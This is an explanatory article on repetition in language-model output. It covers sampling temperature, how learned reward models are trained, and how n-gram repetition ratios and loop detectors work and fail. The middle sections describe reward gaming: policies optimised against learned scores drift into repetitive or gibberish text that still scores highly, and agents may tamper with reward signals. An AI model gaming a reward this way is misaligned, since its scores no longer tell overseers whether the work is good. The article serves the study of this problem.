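# Repetitive text, sampling temperature and learned rewards: how repetition is measured and when it is rewarded

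## Sampling temperature, degenerate text and learned rewards

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, drawing each piece from probabilities that it computes from the text so far. Sometimes it gets stuck repeating itself. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small open model trained to work through problems in writing before it answers. Given a contest problem about pairing letters into two-letter words, the model counted the pairings correctly, derived one simple fact several times, and then repeated "the word is the pair sorted" without ever moving on.

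Any human marker would fail an answer that loops, but the learned scores now largely used to train and select language models do not always penalize such text. These scores come from a second model trained on human judgments. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) trained a translation system to raise a learned quality metric. As the metric rose, the system's long translations grew more repetitive, and the metric scored the very repetitive ones about as high as the rest. The reason a scorer might give a loop an acceptable or even higher score depends partly on how often sampling produces loops, and partly on the data and the objective behind the score.

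### How temperature changes the next token

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In its first and longest phase of training, a model adjusts its parameters so as to give high probability to the token that actually comes next in a large body of text. To generate, it computes a raw score $u_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

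$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at $T = 1$, so the odds are nine to one. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 81 to one, which raises the more likely token's probability to 0.988. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds, three to one, which lowers that probability to 0.75. The difference compounds over a passage. If a model faced this choice twenty times in a row, it would pick the more likely token every time in 12% of cases at $T = 1$, 78% at $T = 0.5$ and 0.3% at $T = 2$.

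Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, and sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature approaches zero. Top-k sampling draws only from the $k$ most likely tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, so the set is small when a few tokens hold most of the probability and larger when it is spread over many. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed top-p in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* to fix bad text, and for some years the justification for it was mostly that it worked. Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) later gave a theoretical reason in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, showing that cutting off tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has some chance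 of occurring in real text.

### Repetition at one end, incoherence at the other

The term "neural text degeneration" comes from Holtzman and colleagues, who used it for output that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop. They had GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with about 760 million parameters, generate 5,000 passages with each decoding method. Each passage continued the opening of a web document for up to 200 tokens. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase of two or more tokens at least three times in a row. By that rule, 73.66% of the passages produced by greedy decoding were repetitive, compared with 0.28% of those written by humans.

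Sampling at $T = 1$ with no cut-off brought the repetition rate down to 0.22%, slightly below the human rate, but the text was terrible. One passage about stranded whales mentioned a migrating "umidauda", apparently a bird. Holtzman and colleagues blamed what they called the unreliable tail, the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together receive more probability than they should. Lowering the temperature reduces the tail's share of probability but makes loops more likely, while raising it increases that share and makes nonsense more likely. Because gibberish can easily have a low repetition rate, a low rate is weak evidence of quality.

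Repetition at low temperature has persisted in models newer than GPT-2. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, measured the share of repeated n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) and found 43% in greedy continuations from their own model, against 0.5% in human text. According to Pipis and colleagues, looping then became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but returned with reasoning models, which produce long chains of working before an answer. At low temperature, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses to contest problems, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it was trained on, looped in 4%. Most providers of reasoning models advise users to keep the temperature high enough to avoid loops. This advice doesn't explain why the loops arise, and proposed causes range from the training objective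 to imperfect learning of hard steps.

### How a reward model gets its scores

A reward model assigns a number to a text. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out the recipe that many later projects follow. People read a Reddit post and two summaries of it, and picked the better summary. The researchers then took a language model, added an output layer that returns a single number, and trained it to predict those choices. Writing $r(x, y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the training minimises the average of

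$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{better}}) - r(x, y_{\text{worse}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

over all the comparisons. A lead of two points corresponds to an 88% predicted chance that a person would choose the leading text. Only differences enter the formula, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing, and the zero is a convention. Stiennon and colleagues placed it at the average score of the human-written summaries.

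In an earlier OpenAI project, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed people four texts at a time and fitted the scores with a softmax over the four. They had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but stopped because good labellers used the scale differently and the ratings drifted as the model's output changed. Labellers also often disagreed when comparing texts. When picking the most positive of four continuations, two labellers made the same choice 38% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

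Other scorers do learn from human judgments. BLEURT, the translation metric in the experiment by Pang and colleagues, learned from human ratings of translations, and some reward functions learn from error spans that experts mark in a text. This training constrains the score only for texts that resemble the judged ones. If the judges saw almost no looping answers, the data barely constrain what a loop should score, and the network has to extrapolate. A scorer with this problem, usually called a lack of coverage, can still do very well on a test set drawn from the same source as its training data, because that test set has almost no loops either.

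### What happens when a model pursues the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n: sample $n$ answers to a prompt, score them all and keep the highest. The language model does not change, so best-of-n can only pick from what the model already produces, but it can still pick rare repetitive answers. If, for example, one answer in a hundred loops, a batch of 64 independent samples has a 47% chance of containing at least one loop, and a reward model that gave loops the highest scores would select it.

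In reinforcement learning, the language model, called the policy, produces an answer, and the reward model scores the whole answer. An algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in early work, then changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. After many rounds, the policy may produce answers that the original model would almost never have produced and that no judge compared.

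To hold it back, researchers subtract a cost for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy's own starting point. In the notation of Ziegler and colleagues, with $\pi$ for the policy and $\rho$ for the reference, the quantity to maximise becomes

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that divergence is penalized. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. For Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty was also part of the task, because they asked people to judge only style and relied on it to keep the text coherent.

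The best possible policy under this objective is $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model $\rho$ loops 1% of the time and the reward model scores loops one point above everything else. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy loops 2.7% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, it loops 99.6% of the time.

The reference probability $\rho$ matters as much as $\beta$. The KL penalty is small for text that is already likely under the reference, and repetitive text is often likely under a model trained to predict the next token. Pang and colleagues point out this weakness of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues built a temperature below one into the reference itself (0.7 for the style tasks), so their penalty measured distance from a model that already favoured its most likely tokens.

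They also ran the experiment without the KL penalty. The reward was a classifier's estimate that a text was a positive review, and the policy had 24 tokens to continue a passage from a novel. It produced "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" for every passage, which the classifier rated 99.97% positive on average. When they replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness, the policy produced different gibberish with the same score.

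Less drastic versions of this follow a fairly regular pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human labels by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices and optimised against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n it followed $d(a - bd)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, so the gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at $d = a/b$. The divergence for best-of-n can be calculated from $n$ as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 for $n = 1000$.

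For reinforcement learning, the curve had a different shape but still rose and then fell. The KL penalty, though popular, ended the climb earlier, much as stopping the training early would have done, without improving the gold score available at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. More comparisons improved the proxy, but Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a policy should be allowed to move given the number of comparisons used to learn its reward.

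### Reward exploits and their other names

A reward exploit is a pattern that raises the score without improving the text. The literature has several names for it and uses them inconsistently. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, uses "reward hacking" for exploits both in training and when a finished model is in use. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves that term for exploits in training and calls the behaviour of deployed models "specification gaming". Pang and colleagues prefer "reward gaming" because "reward hacking" also covers an agent that tampers with the reward signal itself, for instance by running code that rewrites it, which a translation system that repeats itself does not do. Gao and colleagues use "overoptimisation" for the falling part of the curve, without specifying a particular pattern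 in the text.

Loops in a trained model's output can be an exploit of the reward, but the text alone does not prove it. The starting model may have looped just as often, in which case the reward merely failed to remove the looping. To show an exploit, researchers also need the scores. Loops must score at least as high as better answers the model could have given, and they should become more frequent as training optimizes for the score.

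### Repetition inside one answer and sameness across answers

A model can repeat itself within a single answer, as in the letter-pairing problem, or it can give nearly the same fluent answer to everyone. The subject here is repetition within an answer. Low temperature encourages both kinds, and both appeared in the no-penalty run by Ziegler and colleagues, where the model gave nearly the same answer for every passage and used "easily" three times in each.

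Repetition within a passage and similarity between passages can vary independently, so they need separate measures. Holtzman and colleagues counted loops within each passage and measured similarity with Self-BLEU, which scores the overlap between one passage and all the others. With top-k sampling at $k = 40$, only 0.78% of passages ended in a loop, but the passages resembled one another more than human ones do, with a Self-BLEU of 0.39 compared with 0.31 for human text. A statistic that pools many answers before counting repeats will conflate the two.

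Several kinds of study provide evidence on whether learned rewards favour repetitive text. Temperature sweeps sample the same model at several settings and count the repeats, which shows how often a reward model would encounter loops but not how it would score them. Theoretical work and experiments on small, purpose-built models examine the causes, but in settings that differ from the models people use. The most direct test is to score repeated text with a finished reward model, though a policy in training may never produce the text that the experimenter wrote. Training runs show what the policy does produce, but the policy and its text change together, so tracing a rise in repetition to the reward takes care. Trials of remedies, such as penalties on repeated n-grams, provide a further check. If a change to the reward removes the loops without altering the rest of the training, the reward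 was probably part of the cause.

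## How n-gram repetition ratios are computed

A text of $N$ tokens contains $N-n+1$ n-grams, because a window n tokens wide can start at every position except the last $n-1$. The usual measures of repetition slide this window along the text and count how many different n-grams turn up:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{N-n+1}, \qquad \text{rep-}n = 1 - \text{distinct-}n$$

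Rep-n is the share of n-grams in a text that repeat an earlier one. It is 0 when no n-gram occurs twice, and it approaches 1 when a short loop fills a long text. The calculation needs only the text and takes very little time, so researchers can run it on every sample in a training run.

### One sentence written twice

The sentence "the cat sat on the mat ." has seven tokens, counting the full stop. Written twice, it has 14 tokens and 13 bigrams (runs of two tokens). The first copy contains six distinct bigrams, from "the cat" to "mat .", and the join between the copies adds a seventh, ". the". The other six are repeats, so rep-2 is 6/13, or 0.46. There are also seven distinct trigrams out of 12, so rep-3 is 5/12, or 0.42, and seven distinct four-grams out of 11, so rep-4 is 4/11, or 0.36.

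The count of different n-grams is seven every time because the window can start at only seven points in the sentence before it meets the same tokens again. The same holds for any loop. If a cycle of $p$ distinct tokens fills a text of $N$ tokens, and the text is long enough for the window to have started at every point in the cycle, then

$$\text{rep-}n = 1 - \frac{p}{N-n+1}$$

Until then every n-gram is new and rep-n is zero. The example fits the formula for $n \ge 2$ because no pair of neighbouring tokens occurs twice in the sentence, even though "the" does. The formula fails for single tokens because the sentence has six different tokens instead of seven, so rep-1 is 0.57.

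For a passage much longer than $n$, written out $k$ times, the formula gives roughly $1 - 1/k$. The length of the passage hardly matters. A 700-token proof written twice has a rep-2 of 0.50, close to the 0.46 of the sentence about the cat. But the ratio does depend on where the text stops. If a model repeats the seven-token sentence until it reaches a length limit, the same behavior gives a rep-2 of 0.86 with a limit of 50 tokens, 0.96 with the 200 tokens that Holtzman and colleagues allowed, and 0.999 with a limit of 8,192.

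### Distinct-n began as a measure of dull replies

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) introduced distinct-1 and distinct-2 in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* as measures that would rise when chatbot replies became more varied. Giving everyone the same answer was more of a problem for their chatbots than looping. On film dialogue, four stock replies, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of the standard model's output.

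Li and colleagues divided the number of different bigrams by the number of generated tokens, whereas later papers that use the same name for their formula divide by the number of bigrams. The doubled sentence would therefore score 7/14, or 0.50, instead of 0.54. The gap is wider for short replies. A five-word reply contains four bigrams, so a collection of five-word replies cannot score above 0.8 even if no bigram recurs.

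They also seem to have pooled all the replies before counting. They limited candidate replies to 20 tokens, so a single reply could not have a distinct-1 below 1/20, or 0.05. One of their improved systems scored 0.0184 on film dialogue, which is possible only if the count covers multiple replies. Pooling suited their purpose, but it is unsuitable for detecting loops because it also counts repetition between replies. If a model gives the same answer to 100 prompts, and no n-gram repeats within that answer, rep-n is zero for each answer but 0.99 for the pooled answers.

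### Combining several values of n

Short n-grams recur in any text and long ones recur mostly in loops, so some researchers combine several lengths into one score. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, multiplied three of them:

$$\text{diversity}(y) = \prod_{n=2}^{4} \big(1 - \text{rep-}n(y)\big)$$

Quark trains a language model to increase any given reward. Here the reward was this product, so the model earned a higher reward when a larger share of its n-grams were distinct. The doubled sentence scores 0.54 × 0.58 × 0.64, or 0.20. Each factor falls roughly as $1/k$ for $k$ copies, so the product falls roughly as $1/k^3$. Three copies score 0.05 and ten copies score about 0.001.

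A reward shaped like this hardly distinguishes a bad loop from a slightly worse one, since cutting ten copies to nine adds only 0.0004. In most reinforcement learning, that would leave a badly looping model with almost no signal to improve. Quark largely avoids this because it uses the reward only to rank samples, so a sample with nine copies still ranks above one with ten. It then sorts the samples into equal-sized groups (eight groups in the repetition experiment) and trains the model to associate each group with its own label.

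Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, needed a warning signal and not a reward. They were training models on mathematics problems with reward models that score each step of a solution, and they noticed that reward exploits typically took the form of very repetitive text. To track this they defined a repeat score:

$$\text{repeat score} = \max(\text{rep-}2, \text{rep-}3)$$

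For a single text, the repeat score always equals rep-2, even though it is defined as the maximum of rep-2 and rep-3. Every repeated trigram starts with a repeated bigram, but the last repeated bigram in a text cannot start a repeated trigram, because the bigram one token later would then be a repeat too. A text with repeated bigrams therefore has at least one fewer repeated trigram. This difference outweighs rep-3's slightly smaller denominator, so rep-3 never exceeds rep-2. The same argument works for every n, which is why the figures for the doubled sentence fall from 0.46 to 0.42 to 0.36.

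### Counting tokens instead of n-grams

A repetition penalty can also depend on how much of the text lies inside repeated passages. In *HAPO*, Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems in fewer tokens, and in one variant they subtracted a repetition penalty from the reward. They counted the tokens in trigrams that occur more than once in an answer, divided by the answer's total number of tokens, and gave the result a weight of 1.0. A correct answer earned one point before the adjustment for length, so the penalty could cancel that point if the answer was fully repetitive.

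Their description leaves open whether the first occurrence of a repeated trigram counts, so anyone who wants to reproduce the penalty has to look at the code. In the doubled sentence, five trigrams occur twice, and together they cover every token of both copies. If all occurrences count, the share of repeated tokens is 14/14, or 1.0, and a correct answer that states everything twice loses its whole point. If only the later occurrences count, the share is 7/14, or 0.5, and the answer keeps half its point. Rep-3 for the same text is 0.42.

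### Counting how often one passage returns

A ratio describes the whole text, but Pipis and colleagues wanted a yes-or-no test for whether a model had got stuck, so they marked a response as looping if it contained the same 30-gram at least 20 times. The occurrences may overlap, so a cycle of $p$ tokens has to run for $19p + 30$ tokens to meet this threshold. The sentence about the cat would have to continue for 163 tokens, or a little over 23 copies.

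The rule also could not detect cycles longer than about 1,580 tokens in the study's reasoning models, because their responses were limited to about 30,000 tokens, too few for a longer cycle to occur 20 times. Pipis and colleagues lowered the threshold from 20 occurrences to 10 for ordinary instruction-tuned models, whose answers are shorter.

They tested how much the results depended on these two numbers. The table shows the share of responses marked as looping for four of their models, run at temperature zero on problems from a high-school mathematics contest.

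| Model | 10-gram, 10 times | 10-gram, 20 times | 30-gram, 20 times | 30-gram, 60 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64% | 47% | 37% | 22% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 84% | 59% | 30% | 27% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 72% | 37% | 10% | 9% |
| QwQ-32B | 49% | 16% | 4% | 3% |

The loosest rule marks nearly half of QwQ-32B's responses as loops, while the standard rule marks one in 25. Pipis and colleagues read the responses that only the loosest rule had caught and found that nearly all were false alarms. In one solution, the calculation required repeated use of the expression $(33/(2\sqrt{14}))y$, which is long enough in tokens to fill a 10-gram.

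The numbers are steadier around the standard setting, where Pipis and colleagues write that small adjustments do not affect the order of the models. This holds within each family of models but not quite across families. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B loops more than OpenThinker3-1.5B when the rule requires 20 occurrences, but less when it requires 60. One possible reason is that the larger model's loops are longer, since the rule cannot detect cycles longer than about 510 tokens at 60 occurrences.

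### Measuring repeats without choosing n

All of these measures require someone to pick n in advance. Comparing suffixes avoids this. A suffix is the part of a text from some position to the end, and the longest common prefix of two suffixes is the number of tokens for which they agree before they first differ. For each position $i$, let $L_i$ be the longest common prefix between the suffix that starts there and any suffix that starts earlier. In the doubled sentence these values are

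$$0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1$$

The 1 in the first copy comes from the second "the", which matches the first "the" for only one token because the next words, "mat" and "cat", differ. The 7 marks the start of the second copy.

An n-gram is a repeat exactly when $L_i$ at its starting position is at least $n$, so every rep-n can be computed from this one list. Six of the values are 2 or more, which gives the rep-2 of 6/13 found earlier, and five are 3 or more, which gives the rep-3 of 5/12. The largest value is the length of the longest passage that occurs twice. When a cycle of $p$ tokens repeats to fill $N$ tokens, this length is $N - p$, so it keeps growing with the loop after rep-n has levelled off near 1. A score based on these values, such as their average or maximum, can therefore distinguish a loop of 500 tokens from one of 5,000, while rep-2 barely differs between them.

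### What counts as a token

Before applying the formulas, researchers have to decide how to split the text into tokens and what to remove from it. Splitting words into fragments usually raises the ratio. For example, a 100-word passage might contain a long surname ten times without repeating any pair of words. Counted in words, its rep-2 is zero. If the model's tokenizer breaks the surname into three pieces and leaves the other words whole, the passage has 120 tokens, and the two bigrams inside the surname recur nine times each. Rep-2 is then 18/119, or about 0.15.

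Lower-casing does not change the ratio for a perfect loop, because the capitals repeat too. It matters when a phrase recurs at a different position in a sentence. For example, "The cat sat on the mat . On the mat the cat sat ." has a rep-2 of 0.15 as written and 0.31 in lower case, because "The cat" then matches "the cat" and "On the" matches "on the".

Zhang and colleagues apply several such steps to their text before counting. They convert it to lower case, make the quotation marks uniform, delete code blocks and all typeset mathematics, and split the rest into words, numbers and basic punctuation. Deleting the mathematics is a sensible precaution for mathematics problems, since a correct solution has to restate its formulas, and it would have removed the false alarm with the long expression. But it can also raise the ratio. For example, "so x = 1 . so x = 2 . so x = 3 ." has a rep-2 of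 0.36 when every symbol counts as a token. With the equations deleted, only "so . so . so ." remains, and rep-2 is 0.60. By contrast, a loop that lies entirely inside a displayed formula is deleted before counting, so it doesn't raise the ratio.

### How the choice of n changes the result

Two texts can have similar rep-2 ratios but very different rep-4 ratios. Ordinary prose often reuses pairs such as "of the" but repeats longer runs much less, so its ratio falls quickly as n grows. In a loop, the ratio hardly falls. Lu and colleagues list figures for a small GPT-2 model decoded greedily on Wikipedia text. With standard training, rep-2 was 69% and rep-3 was 65%. After unlikelihood training, which penalizes the model for giving probability to repeated tokens, rep-2 was 24% and rep-3 was 13%. Most of the repeated bigrams in the first model's text were therefore part of longer repeats, while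 many of those in the second model's text were not.

The right n depends on how the ratio is used. A small n suits a warning signal because it picks up repetition after only a few repeated phrases, but in a penalty it also penalizes normal writing. Huang and colleagues suspected that their trigram penalty was too strong and suggested longer n-grams and a lower weight. A detector that must classify individual responses correctly needs a much larger n, a high minimum number of repeats, or both.

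### Comparing figures between papers

Lu and colleagues write rep-n on a scale from 0 to 100, while Zhang and colleagues use 0 to 1, but this is only a difference in notation. Inconsistent names are more confusing. In the *Quark* experiments on repetition, "diversity" means the product of three factors, but in the same paper's experiments on toxic language it means the number of different n-grams divided by the length of the text. *Quark* also uses a measure called "rep", without a number, which is the share of next-token predictions that repeat something from the preceding passage. These predictions are made while the model reads human-written text, so "rep" does not measure repetition in generated text.

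Converting one paper's numbers into another's notation can therefore be misleading. On Twitter conversations, the baseline chatbot of Li and colleagues had a distinct-2 of 0.107. Subtracting that from one gives an apparent rep-2 of 0.89, well above the 0.69 of the GPT-2 model that kept repeating itself. But the chatbot's replies were short, and most could not have contained much repetition. Its figure is high because the same few phrases came up across thousands of conversations.

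Comparing ratios within one paper is much safer than comparing them between papers, provided the same code counted every text and the length limit was the same throughout. The only dependable way to compare ratios between papers is to recount the original outputs with one script.

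## What n-gram ratios miss

Even when the same script counts every text, a useless answer can have a lower repetition ratio than a good one. The ratio measures only how many n-grams recur in exactly the same form. It does not depend on where the repeats occur, and it does not count ideas repeated in different words.

### Longer texts repeat more

Longer texts reuse more of their words, partly because they stay on one subject and partly by chance. To see the effect of chance alone, suppose a program draws words from a list of 1,000, all equally likely. A text of 100 words will contain about 95 different ones, so distinct-1 is 0.95. It falls to 0.63 at 1,000 words and 0.10 at 10,000, although the program still chooses words in the same way. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to research on children's speech in the 1940s, where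 the ratio fell as a child said more.

Length affects the scores of real text too. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) scored 500 news articles by adding up distinct-1 to distinct-4, so the highest possible score was 4. The full articles, which averaged 452 words, scored 2.64, while their first three sentences scored 3.04.

The usual correction is truncation, which means cutting every text to the same length before counting, as *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023) does. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* tried it on news summaries by six models, using the compression ratio, a text's size divided by its compressed size, which is higher for repetitive text. Truncation changed the ranking. StableLM wrote the longest summaries and at first had the highest ratio, 2.72. Truncation lowered its ratio to 2.39 and raised Llama-2's from 2.54 to 2.96,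 the highest of the six. Llama-2 may have opened many summaries with the same stock phrase, which would fill more of a short excerpt. Truncation also discards the end of a long text, where a loop is most likely.

Other corrections keep the whole text. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) uses several, including the share of different words averaged over a sliding window, and the average number of words it takes for that share to drop below a threshold. It also ranks each response only against others of similar length. Liu and colleagues instead divide the number of different tokens, $N$, by the number that chance would produce:

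$$\text{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

Here $C$ is the total number of tokens, $V$ is the vocabulary size, and EAD stands for expectation-adjusted distinct. The denominator is the expected number of different tokens in $C$ equally likely draws, so the program with 1,000 words scores about 1 at every length. The correction worked less well on Twitter posts, where the adjusted score still fell with length. Liu and colleagues tested it on single words. For trigrams, the same formula would correct almost nothing, because trigrams drawn at random from a full vocabulary hardly ever repeat.

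*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) notes that diversity scores from a model judge cannot be reliably adjusted for length. It instead adds a length penalty during training so that the models being compared write stories of similar length.

### A short loop in a long answer

Suppose a model writes 1,800 tokens without repeating a trigram and then cycles through a ten-token phrase for the last 200. Only 188 of the 1,998 trigrams are repeats, so rep-3 is 0.094, even though the model never got out of the loop. The rule that Pipis and colleagues used doesn't flag this answer either. It requires the same 30-gram to appear at least 20 times, and a ten-token cycle has to run for 220 tokens to do that.

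Measuring repetition in windows helps if researchers look at the most repetitive window. With windows of 100 tokens, the average rep-3 for this answer is 0.07 but the highest is 0.90, so averaging across windows would also hide the loop.

A detector can also check only the end of the answer, since a model that cannot leave a loop is still in it at the length limit. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, edited the weights of Google's Gemma 4 models to stop them looping. Their detector flags an output that ends with the same passage of 5 to 40 tokens at least three times in a row. It would catch the ten-token phrase after 30 tokens, but would miss any loop, however long, that the model left before finishing.

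### Loops that change a little each time

Numbering repeated text can hide the repetition from ratios that use longer n-grams. Suppose a model writes "Step 1 : check again Step 2 : check again" and continues to step 100. If each word, number and punctuation mark is one token, rep-3 is 0.40, rep-4 is 0.20 and rep-5 is zero. Only four tokens separate one number from the next, so every run of five tokens includes a number that makes it unique.

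Lazaridis and colleagues found this pattern when they asked Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest of the four models they tested, to list the 88 constellations. The first 47 entries were mostly correct, and the other 41 were all "Volans", each with its own number. Counted in words and punctuation marks, those 41 entries have a rep-3 of about 0.25 and a rep-4 of zero. To catch such lists, the detector also strips list markers and flags any four consecutive lines that are then identical.

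Even that misses paraphrased repetition. Pipis and colleagues describe a model that had to count the eight-digit numbers divisible by 22 that use each digit from 1 to 8 once. Several times, it made the same mistake in the test for divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction and started again. An answer like this can repeat its reasoning without repeating any long passage. Lazaridis and colleagues use the term "doom looping" for a related failure, in which a model uses thousands of tokens rephrasing a fact it cannot recall. When they let their two larger edited models write longer answers, a larger share of the remaining failures were doom looping. A drop in detected loops can therefore partly reflect a shift to repetition that the detector misses. A policy can also learn this shift in training.

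A model can also repeat its meaning before it repeats its wording. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that before a reasoning model gets stuck in a loop of restating the same sentences, it often changes direction with a word such as "But" or "Wait". In those cases, an n-gram ratio rises only after the model has gone wrong.

### Random text gets a perfect score

Suppose a program picks 200 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. There is about a one-in-three chance that some token occurs twice and almost no chance that any pair of adjacent tokens does. Rep-2, rep-3 and rep-4 are therefore almost certainly zero, which gives the diversity product that Lu and colleagues used as a reward its maximum value of 1. EAD's correction for length doesn't help, because Liu and colleagues built its denominator from equally likely tokens, which makes random text the standard for every EAD score.

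*Information-Theoretic Foundations of Online Temperature Sampling* (Sima, Grama and colleagues, 2026) compares samplers only at equal cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the chosen tokens are under the model. This keeps samplers from getting credit for nonsense. It can't replace a loop detector, because a model usually assigns high probability to its own loops.

### Repetition that belongs in the text

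Good text can be much more repetitive than a bad answer. In a villanelle, a 19-line poem, two lines each appear four times. If every line has eight words and nothing else recurs, the poem's rep-3 is 0.24, more than twice that of the 2,000-token answer that ended in a loop.

Data formats repeat even more. Suppose a model correctly lists people in JSON, with records such as `{"name": "Ann", "age": 31},`. Each record has 16 tokens if every punctuation mark counts as one, and only the name and age change. In a long list where no name or age recurs, rep-3 is about 0.63, compared with 0.40 for the "check again" loop. Changing n does not make the loop score higher than the valid list, because the list has the higher ratio for every n from 1 to 8 and both ratios are zero for larger n.

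Code has the same problem. Lazaridis and colleagues applied a strong penalty on repeated tokens to a Gemma model, and in 22 of 30 attempts at one programming task, the model ran to the length limit while its code got steadily worse. It had invented a command, `writable!`, after the penalty made the correct `writeln!` less likely. The same penalty changed "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus".

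A repetition count that exempts formatting characters can miss loops. DRY, a widely used sampling method, lowers the probability of any token that would extend an exact repeat, but it stops matching at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, found that loops are most common in text full of these characters. With default sampling settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of its answers to prompts for structured output and in none of its answers to prose prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 16% and 7%. With DRY on, 199 loops remained across six models, and none of them had more than seven tokens in a row without an exempt character. Removing the exemption damaged formatting in an evaluation by DRY's developer and colleagues, which Chen and Wang cite.

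Their own proposal ignores the exemptions and counts how often the same token has followed the same 24 tokens. The count stays at zero for the list of names and ages, however long it gets, because no run of more than eight tokens recurs. It also stays at zero for the "check again" loop, where the longest recurring run is four tokens.

### Matching passages that are nearly the same

Approximate recurrence relaxes the requirement for an exact match. Sima and colleagues compare blocks of $m$ consecutive words. The Hamming distance $d_H$ between two blocks is the number of places where their words differ. The block that starts at position $t$ counts as a repeat if some earlier position $s$ satisfies

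$$d_H(x_t \ldots x_{t+m-1},\; x_s \ldots x_{s+m-1}) \le \tau m$$

where $\tau$ is the tolerance, and the measure is the share of positions that count as repeats. Their main setting is $m = 16$ and $\tau = 0.1$, which allows one word in a block to differ. Before comparing, they put the text in lower case, remove the punctuation and collapse the digits so that different numbers match.

Removing punctuation and collapsing numbers helps detect the "check again" loop more than the tolerance does. Each step becomes the same four words, so the blocks match exactly. If the model had written "Step one", "Step two" and so on, four of the 16 words in each block would differ, and a match would need a tolerance of 0.25. A tolerance that high makes accidental matches more likely, especially in short blocks.

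Hamming distance also handles added words badly. A single extra word in the middle of a block shifts every later word by one place, so about half the block no longer matches. Sima and colleagues therefore add a sentence-level measure, the share of sentences that closely resemble an earlier one when the comparison allows for inserted and deleted words.

The paper used all these measures to compare fixed-temperature sampling with its own method, which adjusts the temperature during generation. At the same cross-entropy, rep-4 fell from 0.068 with fixed-temperature sampling to 0.043 with the new method. Near-repeated blocks fell from 1.6% to 0.9%, and near-duplicate sentences from 3.4% to 2.1%. Repetition fell by roughly 40% on each measure, so the result is unlikely to depend on one definition.

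### Compression and match lengths

Compression programs shorten a text by replacing a repeated passage with a pointer to its earlier occurrence, so the size of the compressed file reflects how much of the text repeats. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) uses the bit counts from one such scheme. A passage of $L$ tokens that also occurred $D$ tokens earlier takes $\log_2 L + \log_2 D + 1$ bits, and a new token takes $\log_2 V + 1$ bits, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, that is 18 bits per new token.

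With these bit counts, a step in the invented "check again" loop takes 90 bits without compression and about 23 with it (18 for the new number and 5 for a pointer to the other four tokens). The compression ratio is about 3.9, so compression detects this loop, which rep-5 misses. But the valid list of names and ages, also invented, has an even higher ratio, 5.6. Compression does not fix dilution either. The 200 looping tokens shrink from 3,600 bits to 192, but the whole answer shrinks by only 9%.

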